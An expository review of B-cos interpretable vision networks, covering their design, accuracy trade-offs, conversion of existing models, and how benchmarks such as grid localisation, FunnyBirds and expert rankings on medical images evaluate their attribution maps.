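B-cos networks train with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function turns each logit $z$ into a probability, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is $-\log \sigma(z)$ for the correct class and $-\log(1 - \sigma(z))$ for every other class. It shrinks as the correct class's logit rises and as the other logits fall.

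The weights in a B-cos network always have length 1, so training can't raise the logits by making the weights longer, as it can in an ordinary network, but it can still change their direction. Each unit gives its largest output when its weights line up with its input, and the network reaches its maximum only if every unit does. To raise the goldfinch logit on photographs of goldfinches, training therefore has to turn the weights towards something in those photographs. The same weights are used for every goldfinch, so they can't copy any one picture, and they mustn't produce a high goldfinch logit for other birds. As a result, the weights come to match patterns that goldfinch photographs share and other photographs lack.

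This pressure fades once the network is confident. At a logit of 5, the loss for the correct class is only 0.007, which leaves little to gain from better alignment. The CoDA networks had already addressed this by dividing every logit by a constant $T$. With $T = 10$, the logit of 5 becomes 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, so the pressure remains. In 2021, Böhle and colleagues found that a larger $T$ gave maps that more reliably marked the right object. Raising $T$ from 10 to 1000 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 93.2%.

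The upper-bound argument fits the 2022 networks well, but not their successors. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) put back the normalisation layers that the 2022 version had removed. These layers make networks easier to train by rescaling each unit's outputs to a standard spread and then multiplying them by a trainable factor. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out that such a layer cancels any scaling of the weights before it, so fixing the length of those weights to 1 makes no difference. The trainable factor also removes the old upper bound on the output.

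The cosine factor seems to be enough without the bound. Arya and colleagues did not constrain the length of the weights and varied $B$ in a ResNet-18. On a composite of several photographs, the share of positive evidence for a class that fell on the photograph of that class rose from 33.8% at $B = 1$ to 87.4% at $B = 2$.

### What raising B does

Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect of $B$ with a single unit that has to separate a cluster of red points from another class. At $B = 1$ the best weight vector depends on where the other class lies, because a linear classifier only needs a boundary between the two. As $B$ rises, the best vector converges on the direction of the red cluster, wherever the other points are. A point then gets a high score because it resembles the weights, and the weights show what a red point is like. This is the best theoretical reason to expect recognisable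 weights, though the demonstration uses only one unit in two dimensions.

To test on photographs, they trained a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 at seven values of $B$. Each unit in this network is a pair of B-cos units and passes on only the larger of their two outputs.

| $B$ | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
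| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

As $B$ increased, pictures of the weights for horses and cars became more recognisable and the maps located objects better. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower at the highest $B$ than at the best setting. Signals faded from layer to layer at higher $B$, so Böhle and colleagues also adjusted the scaling constants, including $T$, for each value of $B$, which means $B$ was not quite the only thing that changed. Their later networks mostly use $B = 2$.

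### Why colours take six channels

CoDA and B-cos networks receive six numbers for each pixel, $[r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b]$, instead of the usual three. This encoding lets dark pixels contribute and makes it possible to draw the weights in colour.

Alignment determines the direction of the weights but not their length. In the usual encoding, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) has the same direction as a pure red one (1, 0, 0), so a weight vector that matches one also matches the other. Adding three channels that hold one minus each original value turns the pixels into (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which point in different directions. Every colour then has its own direction, so a program can convert weights back into colours.

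However, the encoding doesn't treat all pixels alike. The six numbers always add up to 3, but as a vector a black or white pixel has length 1.73 and a mid-grey one 1.22. A unit's largest possible output depends on the length of its input, so grey areas can still contribute somewhat less, which could matter for X-rays.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

In 2022 Böhle and colleagues converted four standard designs and trained them from scratch on ImageNet. Compared with the conventional versions, the results ranged from 0.6 points better for VGG-11 to 1.9 points worse for InceptionNet. Training and running the networks took up to 60% longer. The 2023 extension covered many more designs, including transformers. The table shows some of its results.

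| Network | B-cos (%) | Conventional (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.1 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-152, long training | 80.2 | 82.3 | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, long training | 77.5 | 82.5 | −5.0 |
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0 | 70.3 | −10.3 |
| ViT-Base | 74.4 | 75.3 | −0.9 |
| ViT-Large with convolutional stem | 77.8 | 77.9 | −0.1 |

The 80.2% model went through the training images 600 times instead of the usual 90. Böhle and colleagues called its accuracy unprecedented for a network with such detailed built-in explanations, though it was still 2.1 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-152. ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional design, lost 4 to 5 points. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the long training schedule suits ConvNeXt because other researchers had tuned the schedule for that design. Small transformers lost the most accuracy, and large ones lost very little.

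Much of the drop in performance for convolutional networks probably comes from removing biases, not from alignment. When Böhle and colleagues trained the conventional networks without biases too, the B-cos versions performed better in nine of eleven cases. Keeping the biases isn't a good option, since they can be decisive. In some small CIFAR-10 networks with biases, they accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits.

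A transformer's attention layers fit into the product $W(x)$ without conversion, because they already multiply their input by a matrix that depends on it. But vision transformers also add a learned code to each patch to mark its position, and B-cos transformers keep these codes. Part of the logit then comes from the codes, so the pixels' contributions add up to it only approximately, rather than exactly as they do in B-cos convolutional networks. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it doesn't harm the maps in practice.

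### Converting networks that already exist

Arya and colleagues found that they could convert a conventional network into a B-cos network instead of training one from scratch. A conventional network is already close to a B-cos network, but it has $B = 1$ and uses biases. B-cos networks take six input channels, one for each colour and one for its complement, so the researchers put half of each first-layer weight on the colour and minus half on its complement. The usual preprocessing subtracts the average, which makes the complement the negative of the colour, so the output stays the same. They then delete the biases and set $B$ to 2. These two steps change what the network computes, so they retrain it.

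Across twelve designs, the converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. Five of the twelve were also more accurate than the conventional networks they started from, but the converted networks had extra training. Conventional networks given the same extra training were more accurate than the converted ones in ten of the twelve designs, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Readable weights therefore still reduce accuracy, though usually not by much.

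After a single pass through the training images, the converted networks' maps already looked much like those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues conclude that conventional networks may be closer to interpretable ones than people had thought. If so, alignment may mostly expose features the network had already learned, rather than teach it more human ones. The quick conversion weakens the idea that the design produces different features, but one pass through ImageNet is over a million pictures, so the networks could still have learned new features during it.

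They also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and retrained the converted version on ImageNet pictures. Without further training, it labelled ImageNet about as well as the original (59% against 60%). It did worse on images less like those in ImageNet. For example, it scored 37% or 38% on both car models and handwritten digits, while the original scored 54% and 58% respectively.

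The CLIP model's maps spread widely over the picture when they explained the model's actual summary of the image. They became sharp when Arya and colleagues instead explained a summary that gave more weight to the parts that best matched the text. The sharp maps explain this second summary exactly, but a reader could easily mistake them for an explanation of CLIP's own score.

### Typical of the class, or meaningful to a person

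Any pattern that helps predict the class lowers the loss, which includes no measure of human reasoning. The weights will therefore align with that pattern whether or not anyone would accept it as evidence.

Böhle and colleagues report that, for gondolas and golf carts, the weights of a B-cos DenseNet-121 sometimes match the surroundings as well as the object. They note that this is to be expected, since no one trained the network to mark only objects. Several units in the same network responded mainly to watermarks, which can help with classification if they occur in only some classes. These networks satisfy premise 2 of the argument from the first section (the weights match patterns typical of the class) but not premise 3 (people recognise the patterns as relevant).

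Some networks did not satisfy premise 2. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues found that certain B-cos networks, including a ResNet-18, drew positive evidence for every class from the border of the image. Every image has a border, so this raised all the logits together. The networks then seemed to use features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. They classified well and their maps were correct, but the positive evidence for the right class lay along the border.

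The cause appears to be the loss, which is lowest when the logits for all classes but one are strongly negative. Böhle and colleagues added a constant to each logit so that a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. They also changed the training target for wrong classes from 0 to $1/C$, which removed any benefit from pushing those logits below zero. After this change, the maps concentrated on the object. The network used the same B-cos units before and after, so alignment alone had not determined whether it used the object in a way people would find natural.

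The evidence for premise 3 is mostly visual. In the 2022 DenseNet-121, units in a middle layer responded to wheels, faces or eyes across changes in colour, size and pose. Böhle and colleagues chose these units from among the most active, named them and checked the 100 images that activated each one most. This is a reasonable way to find good examples, but it can't show how common such units are or whether other people would give them the same names.

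A picture of the weights for a whole class, such as "goldfinch", looks like the bird cut out of the photograph. The program draws only the pixels whose total contribution is positive, and aligned weights reproduce the colours of the pixels they match, so a viewer recognises the bird partly because the picture resembles the original photograph. The picture shows which pixels supported the class and that the weights resemble them, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on the shape of the bill or on a patch of yellow next to a patch of black.

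The resemblance is an effect of alignment and not just of the drawing method, since Arya and colleagues drew the weights of unconverted networks in the same way and the results were hard to interpret. But a goldfinch in the picture is much easier to recognise than the features the network used to identify one.

### When the maps are exact and hard to read

Small design choices can determine whether a person can read a map. Standard normalisation layers subtract an average stored during training, and B-cos networks omit this step because the stored average acts as a bias. When Arya and colleagues restored the step in a converted ResNet-18, accuracy changed by half a point, but the share of evidence on the right photograph fell from 86.8% to 28.8%. For vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues found that starting with four convolutional layers made the maps more coherent and less sparse.

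Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, retrained a B-cos ResNet-50 to detect pneumonia in a set of 26,684 chest X-rays. It classified about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 (both had an AUC of 0.865), but a grid pattern covered its maps. Convolutional networks shrink the image, often by computing a layer only at every second position. Detail too fine for the new spacing then turns into false patterns, an effect called aliasing that also makes striped shirts appear to ripple on television.

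Kleinmann and colleagues instead computed the layer at every position and smoothed the result before discarding the positions in between. They smoothed with either BlurPool, which averages neighbouring values, or FLCPooling, which removes the high frequencies that carry the finest detail. They scored the maps by how much of the positive evidence lay inside boxes marking the diseased areas. They compared the results with those of LayerCAM, a post-hoc method similar to Grad-CAM, applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. The second dataset, VinBigData, has labels and boxes for 14 conditions. In the table, "adjusted" means that the training images were varied slightly and the rarer cases were shown more often.

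| Dataset and training | Ordinary network, LayerCAM (%) | B-cos (%) | B-cos with smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, plain | 23.8 | 11.2 | 28.3 (FLCPooling), 21.5 (BlurPool) |
| Pneumonia, adjusted | 26.2 | 15.4 | 21.1 (FLCPooling), 25.8 (BlurPool) |
| VinBigData, plain | 22.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 (FLCPooling) |
| VinBigData, adjusted | 22.4 | 30.6 | 29.7 (BlurPool) |

On the pneumonia data, the boxes cover 11.65% of the image, so a map that spreads its evidence evenly would put 11.65% of it inside them. The original B-cos maps did no better than that under plain training and only a little better under adjusted training. Smoothing more than doubled the score under plain training. Under adjusted training, the better kind of smoothing was different, and the best B-cos network only matched the post-hoc maps. On VinBigData, smoothing barely changed the score. Kleinmann and colleagues think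 the original version benefited from the tighter framing of the lungs in those X-rays, although its maps still had the grid.

They describe the smoothed networks' maps as more faithful, but the original maps were already exact. Those maps showed a grid because the original network weighted the pixels unevenly. Smoothing produced a different network, whose maps are equally exact but easier to read.

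## Benchmarks that score explanations automatically

It is easy to make a method look good by choosing a few attractive maps, so researchers have also written programs that score explanations without consulting anyone. Much of the evidence that B-cos maps are better than post-hoc ones comes from the grid localisation test, which Böhle and colleagues introduced with the CoDA networks in 2021. They take photographs that the network classifies correctly and very confidently, tile several from different classes into one large picture, and compute an explanation for each of those classes in turn. The score for the class shown in tile $i$ is

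$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside tile } i}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

An ideal map scores 100%. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 11.1% on a grid of nine photographs and 25% on a grid of four.

Older tests measured how much attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that networks also use the background, so these tests penalize a map that correctly shows this. Grid tests avoid the problem by counting the whole tile as correct, but they don't distinguish good evidence from bad within a tile. For a photograph of a tench, a map that put all its attribution on the angler's fingers would get a perfect score.

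### B-cos maps on the grid test

In 2023 Böhle and colleagues built 500 grids and compared the built-in maps with those from several post-hoc methods. They used nine photographs per grid for convolutional networks and four for transformers. The table shows the average share of positive attribution in the correct tile. The last two columns give the results for Integrated Gradients applied to the B-cos network and to the ordinary version of the same design.

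| Network | Built-in B-cos map (%) | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network (%) | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, long training | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-Base | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-Base with convolutional stem | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

These large differences appear in every design tested. For the transformers, Böhle and colleagues also tried Attention Rollout, which multiplies together the attention weights of all layers. It scored 25%, the same as an even spread, because it produces the same map for every class.

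The first two columns of figures describe the same network. A higher score in these columns doesn't mean the built-in map better predicts what happens when the input changes, because the map doesn't account for the change in the cosine.

Noise explains part of the gap. The score counts only positive attribution, so a map with finely mixed positive and negative values that nearly cancel out scores badly even if each tile's total is right. Böhle and colleagues smoothed every map except Grad-CAM's over 15 by 15 pixels to reduce this problem. Rao and colleagues had smoothed much more heavily in 2022. On an ordinary VGG-11, smoothing Integrated Gradients over 257 pixels of a 448-pixel grid raised its score above Grad-CAM's.

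Grad-CAM was the strongest post-hoc competitor to the B-cos maps, but its task is easier because it usually explains only the computation after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to that same layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. The choice of layer also mattered in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025). On a ResNet-18, LRP, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer, scored best when the maps were computed at the input pixels, while Grad-CAM scored best at the final layer.

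Resolution can change the ranking too. In the related "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object. Some methods give a whole region the same highest value, and the usual rule counts a hit if any pixel in that region lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew one pixel at random from the region, and two such methods lost most of their advantage.

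### Evidence in the wrong tile

The grid test assumes that a network finds evidence for a class only in that class's tile. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each photograph correctly when it was shown alone, but in the grid, features of one dog affected the logit for the other breed. A map that shows this effect scores lower on the test, even though it is faithful to the network. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own maps, whose scores improve when only the strongest pixels count.

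Rao and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test, DiFull, in which they pass each photograph in the grid through the network separately and give it its own classifier head. The other tiles can't affect its logit, so any attribution outside the correct tile must be wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have influenced the output. Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero, but they had done poorly on the ordinary grid when attributing the output to input pixels.

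A low grid score can therefore mean that the map is wrong, that it is noisy, or that the network actually used the neighbouring photograph. A high score is good evidence that the map separates one class from another, but little evidence of whether a person would use the same features.

### Medical images

In *On the Suitability of B-cos Networks for the Medical Domain* (2024), Rio-Torto, Gonçalves and colleagues tested B-cos networks on chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, retinas and cervical cells. They trained an ordinary and a B-cos DenseNet-121 on each dataset and scored the attribution maps in several ways. One score, Focus, is a version of the grid test. Another, faithfulness correlation, replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes more when the replaced pixels' attributions have a larger sum.

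The table covers networks pretrained on ImageNet. For the ordinary network, it gives the best result on each score from four post-hoc methods.

| Images | Focus, ordinary | Focus, B-cos | Faithfulness correlation, ordinary | Faithfulness correlation, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.288 | 0.024 |
| Retinas | 0.845 | 0.870 | 0.180 | 0.034 |
| Cervical cells | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
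| Chest X-rays | 0.277 | 0.301 | 0.119 | 0.066 |

The B-cos maps located the right image better on three of the four datasets, but only by two or three points. Rio-Torto and colleagues scored at most 100 images per dataset, and 40 for the cervical cells, so these differences may not mean much. The advantage also depended on pretraining. Without it, the B-cos maps scored 0.585 on both skin lesions and retinas, below the ordinary network's 0.707 and 0.695. The gain was clearest on the chest X-rays, where radiological findings are marked with boxes. The B-cos maps put 28.7% of their positive attribution inside the boxes, against 13.7% for the best post-hoc map of the ordinary network.

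The B-cos maps were clearly worse on faithfulness correlation on three datasets and level on the fourth. They scored better on every dataset except the retinal images on a second faithfulness measure, which removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how quickly the output falls. Slight changes to the input altered the B-cos maps more on all four datasets according to one of the two stability measures, and less according to the other. The B-cos networks were also slightly less accurate on all four datasets and needed about twice as much training time and memory. Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude that B-cos maps are more localised but not clearly better explanations of medical images.

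The conflict between the faithfulness scores is unsurprising. Both are calculated by removing or replacing pixels, and the network's output may change just because the altered images are unlike its training images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 post-hoc methods on an ordinary ResNet-50 by deleting pixels. The ranking changed with what filled the gaps, for example noise, a single colour or the average of the surrounding area.

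### FunnyBirds: images with removable parts

One way around this problem is to train the network on images with parts missing, so that its training data already includes deletions. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-generated cartoon birds. Each bird has a plain body and five removable parts, drawn from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet and 9 tails. The 50 species are a random selection from the 2,592 possible combinations. Each image shows a bird from a random angle, with random lighting and background objects. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

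In half of the training images, Hesse and colleagues remove a random number of the bird's five parts, from none to all. A bird without a tail may fit several species, in which case the training label gives each of them equal probability. At test time, they can draw the same bird and scene without the beak, measure how much the logit falls, and treat that fall as the beak's true importance.

To compare different kinds of explanation, the benchmark converts each explanation into one number per part. For an attribution map, this number is the total attribution within the part's outline. A part counts as important if its share of the map's total exceeds a threshold chosen to suit each method. The benchmark then computes the following scores, all between 0 and 1.

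| Property | Test | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Controlled synthetic data check | The explanation marks a set of parts that is enough to identify the species |
| Completeness | Preservation check | The prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain |
| Completeness | Deletion check | The prediction changes when the marked parts are gone |
| Completeness | Distractibility | The explanation leaves out parts and background objects that hardly affect the logit |
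| Correctness | Single deletion | The explanation ranks the parts in the order of their true importance |
| Contrastivity | Target sensitivity | Explanations for different species highlight the parts that belong to each |

The completeness score includes distractibility because an explanation that marked the whole bird would pass the other three tests. In the distractibility test, anything is unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%. Distractibility has the same weight in the score as the other three tests combined.

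To test target sensitivity, Hesse and colleagues choose two wrong species that each share two parts with the bird in the image. For example, one might share its beak and tail, and the other its wings and feet. The explanation for the first species should then give more weight to the beak and tail than the explanation for the second does, and less weight to the wings and feet. They count only cases where deleting the parts shows that the network itself makes this distinction.

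The formula for single deletion is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\rho_n$ is the Spearman rank correlation, for image $n$, between the importance the explanation gives each part and the fall in the logit when that part is missing. The correlation is 1 if both put the parts in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite, and the formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

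For example, suppose the true order of importance is tail, wings, beak, feet, eyes, and the explanation gives tail, wings, feet, beak, eyes. Two neighbouring parts have swapped places, so two ranks are each off by one. The rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(1^2 + 1^2)}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 0.9$$

and the score is 0.5 + 0.9/2 = 0.95. A random order averages 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is much less impressive than it sounds.

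### What FunnyBirds found

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation. They also recorded background independence, the share of background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. Background independence measures the network rather than its explanation. The "mean" column averages completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean | Background independence |
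|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| ViT-B/16, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 without biases, built-in | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
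| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

BagNet had the highest mean. Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because BagNet processes image regions more independently than other networks do, which suits an attribution map.

The B-cos network had the highest mean score of the methods tested on a ResNet-50, but it led Integrated Gradients by only 0.01. Retraining the ordinary ResNet-50 changed the mean for Integrated Gradients by 0.008, so this lead is too small to rely on. The B-cos network had a larger lead in correctness (0.69 against 0.59) but scored lower on contrastivity. Two post-hoc methods applied to other network designs had higher means than the B-cos network, so the choice of design can matter as much as whether the explanation is built in.

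The B-cos network also relied more on the background. Removing a background object lowered its logit by 5% or more in 13% of cases, which almost never happened with the other networks. Only the birds' parts distinguish the species, so a person who knew the birds would ignore the rest of the scene.

Correctness scores were low throughout the study. The best was 0.79, for a post-hoc method on a transformer, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. The ResNet-50 without biases, whose contributions add up exactly to the logit, scored 0.60, a rank correlation of 0.2. Integrated Gradients on the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.59, so the exact sum did almost nothing to help rank the parts by the effect of removing them. The small network with two hidden units showed that this could happen, and the ResNet-50 without biases is a trained network in which it did.

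Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) extended single deletion to real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 squares, blanked out one square at a time, and compared the drop in the logit with the attribution inside that square. Before testing, they retrained each network on images, half of which had one square missing. After this retraining, the ranking of attribution methods hardly depended on what filled the missing square.

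BagNet's average rank correlation was 0.797, the B-cos ResNet-50's was 0.314, and the best of 19 post-hoc methods on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.255. The deleted squares are larger than the patches BagNet looks at, so most of its evidence comes from within a single square, and the separate contributions predict the effects of deleting squares well. A B-cos network can combine evidence from across the photograph, but its map cannot show those combinations. Seeing only small patches also makes BagNet less accurate. After retraining, it classified 68.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the B-cos network and 76.9% for the ordinary one. Among the networks Hesse and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to have less correct explanations.

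### The revised scores for prototype networks

The 2023 study also included ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. Its explanations had a mean score of 0.48 and a correctness of 0.24, far below what a random order would score. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński objected to how Hesse and colleagues had converted these explanations into numbers.

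ProtoPNet computes a similarity map for each prototype, showing how closely each place in the image matches it. Hesse and colleagues drew a box around the best match and assigned the highest similarity value to the whole box, which can cover almost the entire bird. In one example, the eyes received an importance of 333 because they were inside the box, although their value in the similarity map was 0. Opłatek and colleagues instead weighted each similarity map by how much its prototype counts towards the species, then added up the maps.

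In their original paper, this change appeared to raise correctness from 0.24 to 0.73. They then found an error in the published FunnyBirds code and added a correction. The next table shows both steps on the same ProtoPNet model. Its last row applies the original averaging to the corrected scores.

| Test | Published in 2023 | Code corrected, boxes | Code corrected, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
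| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion (correctness) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity (contrastivity) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement in correctness came from fixing the code. The similarity maps added another 0.08, raising ProtoPNet's score above every correctness score in the 2023 study. Three of the completeness scores fell slightly. Opłatek and colleagues explain that large boxes mark too many parts as important, which makes those tests easier to pass.

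So the 2023 claim that ProtoPNet's explanations are largely incorrect no longer holds, at least for this model. Its contrastivity is still low, meaning that explanations for different species often fail to highlight the parts that belong to each. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) adapted the FunnyBirds scores in a similar way, applied them to several later prototype networks, and also reported important problems with both correctness and contrastivity.

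### Comparing parts as people might

All the scores so far measure where an explanation points or how well it describes the network. A network could do well on all of them while using evidence that no person would accept, and experiments with people have found only a weak link between automatic scores and how much an explanation helps someone. ProtoPNet's explanations rest on the claim that a patch of the new image looks like a patch of a training image. Hesse and colleagues tested whether the two patches show the same kind of part, which comes closer to human judgement than the other scores do.

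Of 1,000 patches, 510 touched a part that also appeared in the matching prototype. In 26.3% of cases, the patch in the new image touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% of the patches contained four or five parts. The figure of 510 probably overstates the agreement, because a patch that covers nearly the whole bird will share a part with almost any prototype. Opłatek and colleagues did not repeat this check, and their revision doesn't address it. A similarity map can correctly show which places the network matched with a prototype even if a person sees no resemblance between them.

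For real photographs of birds, a comparable score called purity measures how consistently a prototype corresponds to one part that people have labelled. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports a purity of 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.93 for a later network, PIP-Net. PIP-Net divides the image into a 28 by 28 grid. When Janusz and colleagues gave it the usual 7 by 7 grid and retrained only the last stage of its backbone, its purity fell to 0.34. A score that depends this much on the set-up is weak evidence about whether a network groups things as people do. Photographs also lack exact outlines of the parts, and Turbé and colleagues note that scores of this kind usually rely on a box of fixed size around a single labelled point.

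FunnyBirds has exact outlines, but its part-matching check still relies on the designers' list of parts. Hesse and colleagues chose the smallest parts that have a one-word name and are attached to the body, and they assumed that most people wouldn't find a beak similar to a wing. They consider this reasonable for their cartoon birds but debatable for real ones. No one asked people to sort the patches. Someone might well group the beak and eyes as a face, or think that a yellow wing looks more like a yellow tail than a blue wing. A network that did the same would fail the check.

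## Expert judgement of what a model looks at

Medical images allow a more direct check on a network's evidence, because a specialist can judge whether a map marks the structures that matter for a diagnosis. Tran and colleagues ran a study of this kind on B-cos transformers and presented it at a medical imaging conference in October 2023. Their claim that alignment leads networks to learn "more biomedically relevant" features depends largely on this study.

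They replaced all the linear transforms in a vision transformer, including those that produce the attention weights, with B-cos transforms using $B = 2$. They expected aligned weights to capture more of the patterns in an image, so that attention could pick those patterns out.

Tran and colleagues randomly selected 32 test images of colon tissue and 56 of single white blood cells. For each image, they made two kinds of map, one showing the attention weights in the last layer and the other using Transformer Attribution, a post-hoc method that combines attention with contributions from other parts of the network. They removed the models' names, shuffled the maps and sent them to two experts in histology (the study of tissue) and cytology (the study of cells). The experts ranked the models by how well each focused on structures that are important for diagnosis according to the medical literature.

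The experts ranked the B-cos models above the ordinary ones. The B-cos maps tended to mark cancer cells, nuclei and cytoplasm, while the ordinary transformer's maps often marked seemingly irrelevant features such as the edges of cells. Tran and colleagues conclude that the B-cos models are "significantly more trustworthy", although they asked the experts about focus, not trust.

A second study used the Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image. Because this attention is hard to display, Tran and colleagues replaced it with ordinary attention in the last layer and showed maps from that layer for 30 tissue images. The B-cos version was again judged better. The main text attributes this judgement to "our pathologists", but the appendix mentions only one expert.

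### From rankings to p-values

Tran and colleagues analysed the main study with a Friedman test, which works on rankings. On each image, the best model gets rank 1, the next best gets rank 2, and so on. If the experts had no preference among $k$ models, each model's average rank would be close to $(k+1)/2$. The test measures how far the averages depart from this:

$$Q = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar r_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

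Here $n$ is the number of images and $\bar r_j$ is the average rank of model $j$. The p-value is the chance of getting a $Q$ at least this large if there were no preference.

For example, suppose an expert ranks four models on 50 images. Two B-cos models have average ranks of 2.1 and 2.3, and two ordinary models have average ranks of 2.7 and 2.9. Then $Q$ is 30 × 0.40 = 12 and p is about 0.007, which is significant. But these averages imply that the expert ranked the ordinary model higher in 35% of comparisons between a B-cos model and an ordinary one. A small p-value is good evidence that a preference exists, but the preference may be modest.

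The Friedman test shows only that some of the models differ. To find out which, Tran and colleagues used Conover's test, which compares two models at a time. It divides the difference between their rank totals by how much such differences vary by chance. Four models make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Conover's test doesn't correct for this, as Real Statistics' *Friedman Test Post Hoc Analysis* points out. Tran and colleagues therefore added a two-stage Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It estimates how many pairs don't really differ, then sets a cut-off that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

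After this correction, some of the B-cos models' leads reached p < 0.05, but others reached only p < 0.1, which researchers usually don't count as significant. The p < 0.05 that Tran and colleagues report in their main text therefore doesn't hold for every comparison.

More basically, these p-values don't show that other experts would agree with the ones who ranked the images. The repeated measurements are images, so a low p-value suggests only that the same experts would have the same preference on more images of the same kind. Tran and colleagues don't report how often their two experts agreed, or whether both ranked both sets of images. If the histologist ranked only the tissue images and the cytologist ranked only the cell images, each set had one judge. The Swin result has the same problem, since it comes from a t-test on one expert's rankings.

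### Which models classified better

The table compares the smaller ordinary and B-cos vision transformers, and the Swin transformers whose maps the expert saw. F1 combines how often a model is correct when it assigns a label with how often it finds the images that have that label. The F1 scores here are probably averaged over classes, which would give rare cell types as much weight as common ones and explain why the scores are so far below accuracy.

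| Design and images | F1, ordinary | F1, B-cos | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, B-cos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, colon tissue | 90.9 | 88.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 57.3 | 54.0 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Vision transformer, second colon dataset after transfer | 57.1 | 61.0 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Swin, colon tissue | 89.8 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| Swin, blood cells | 49.1 | 53.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

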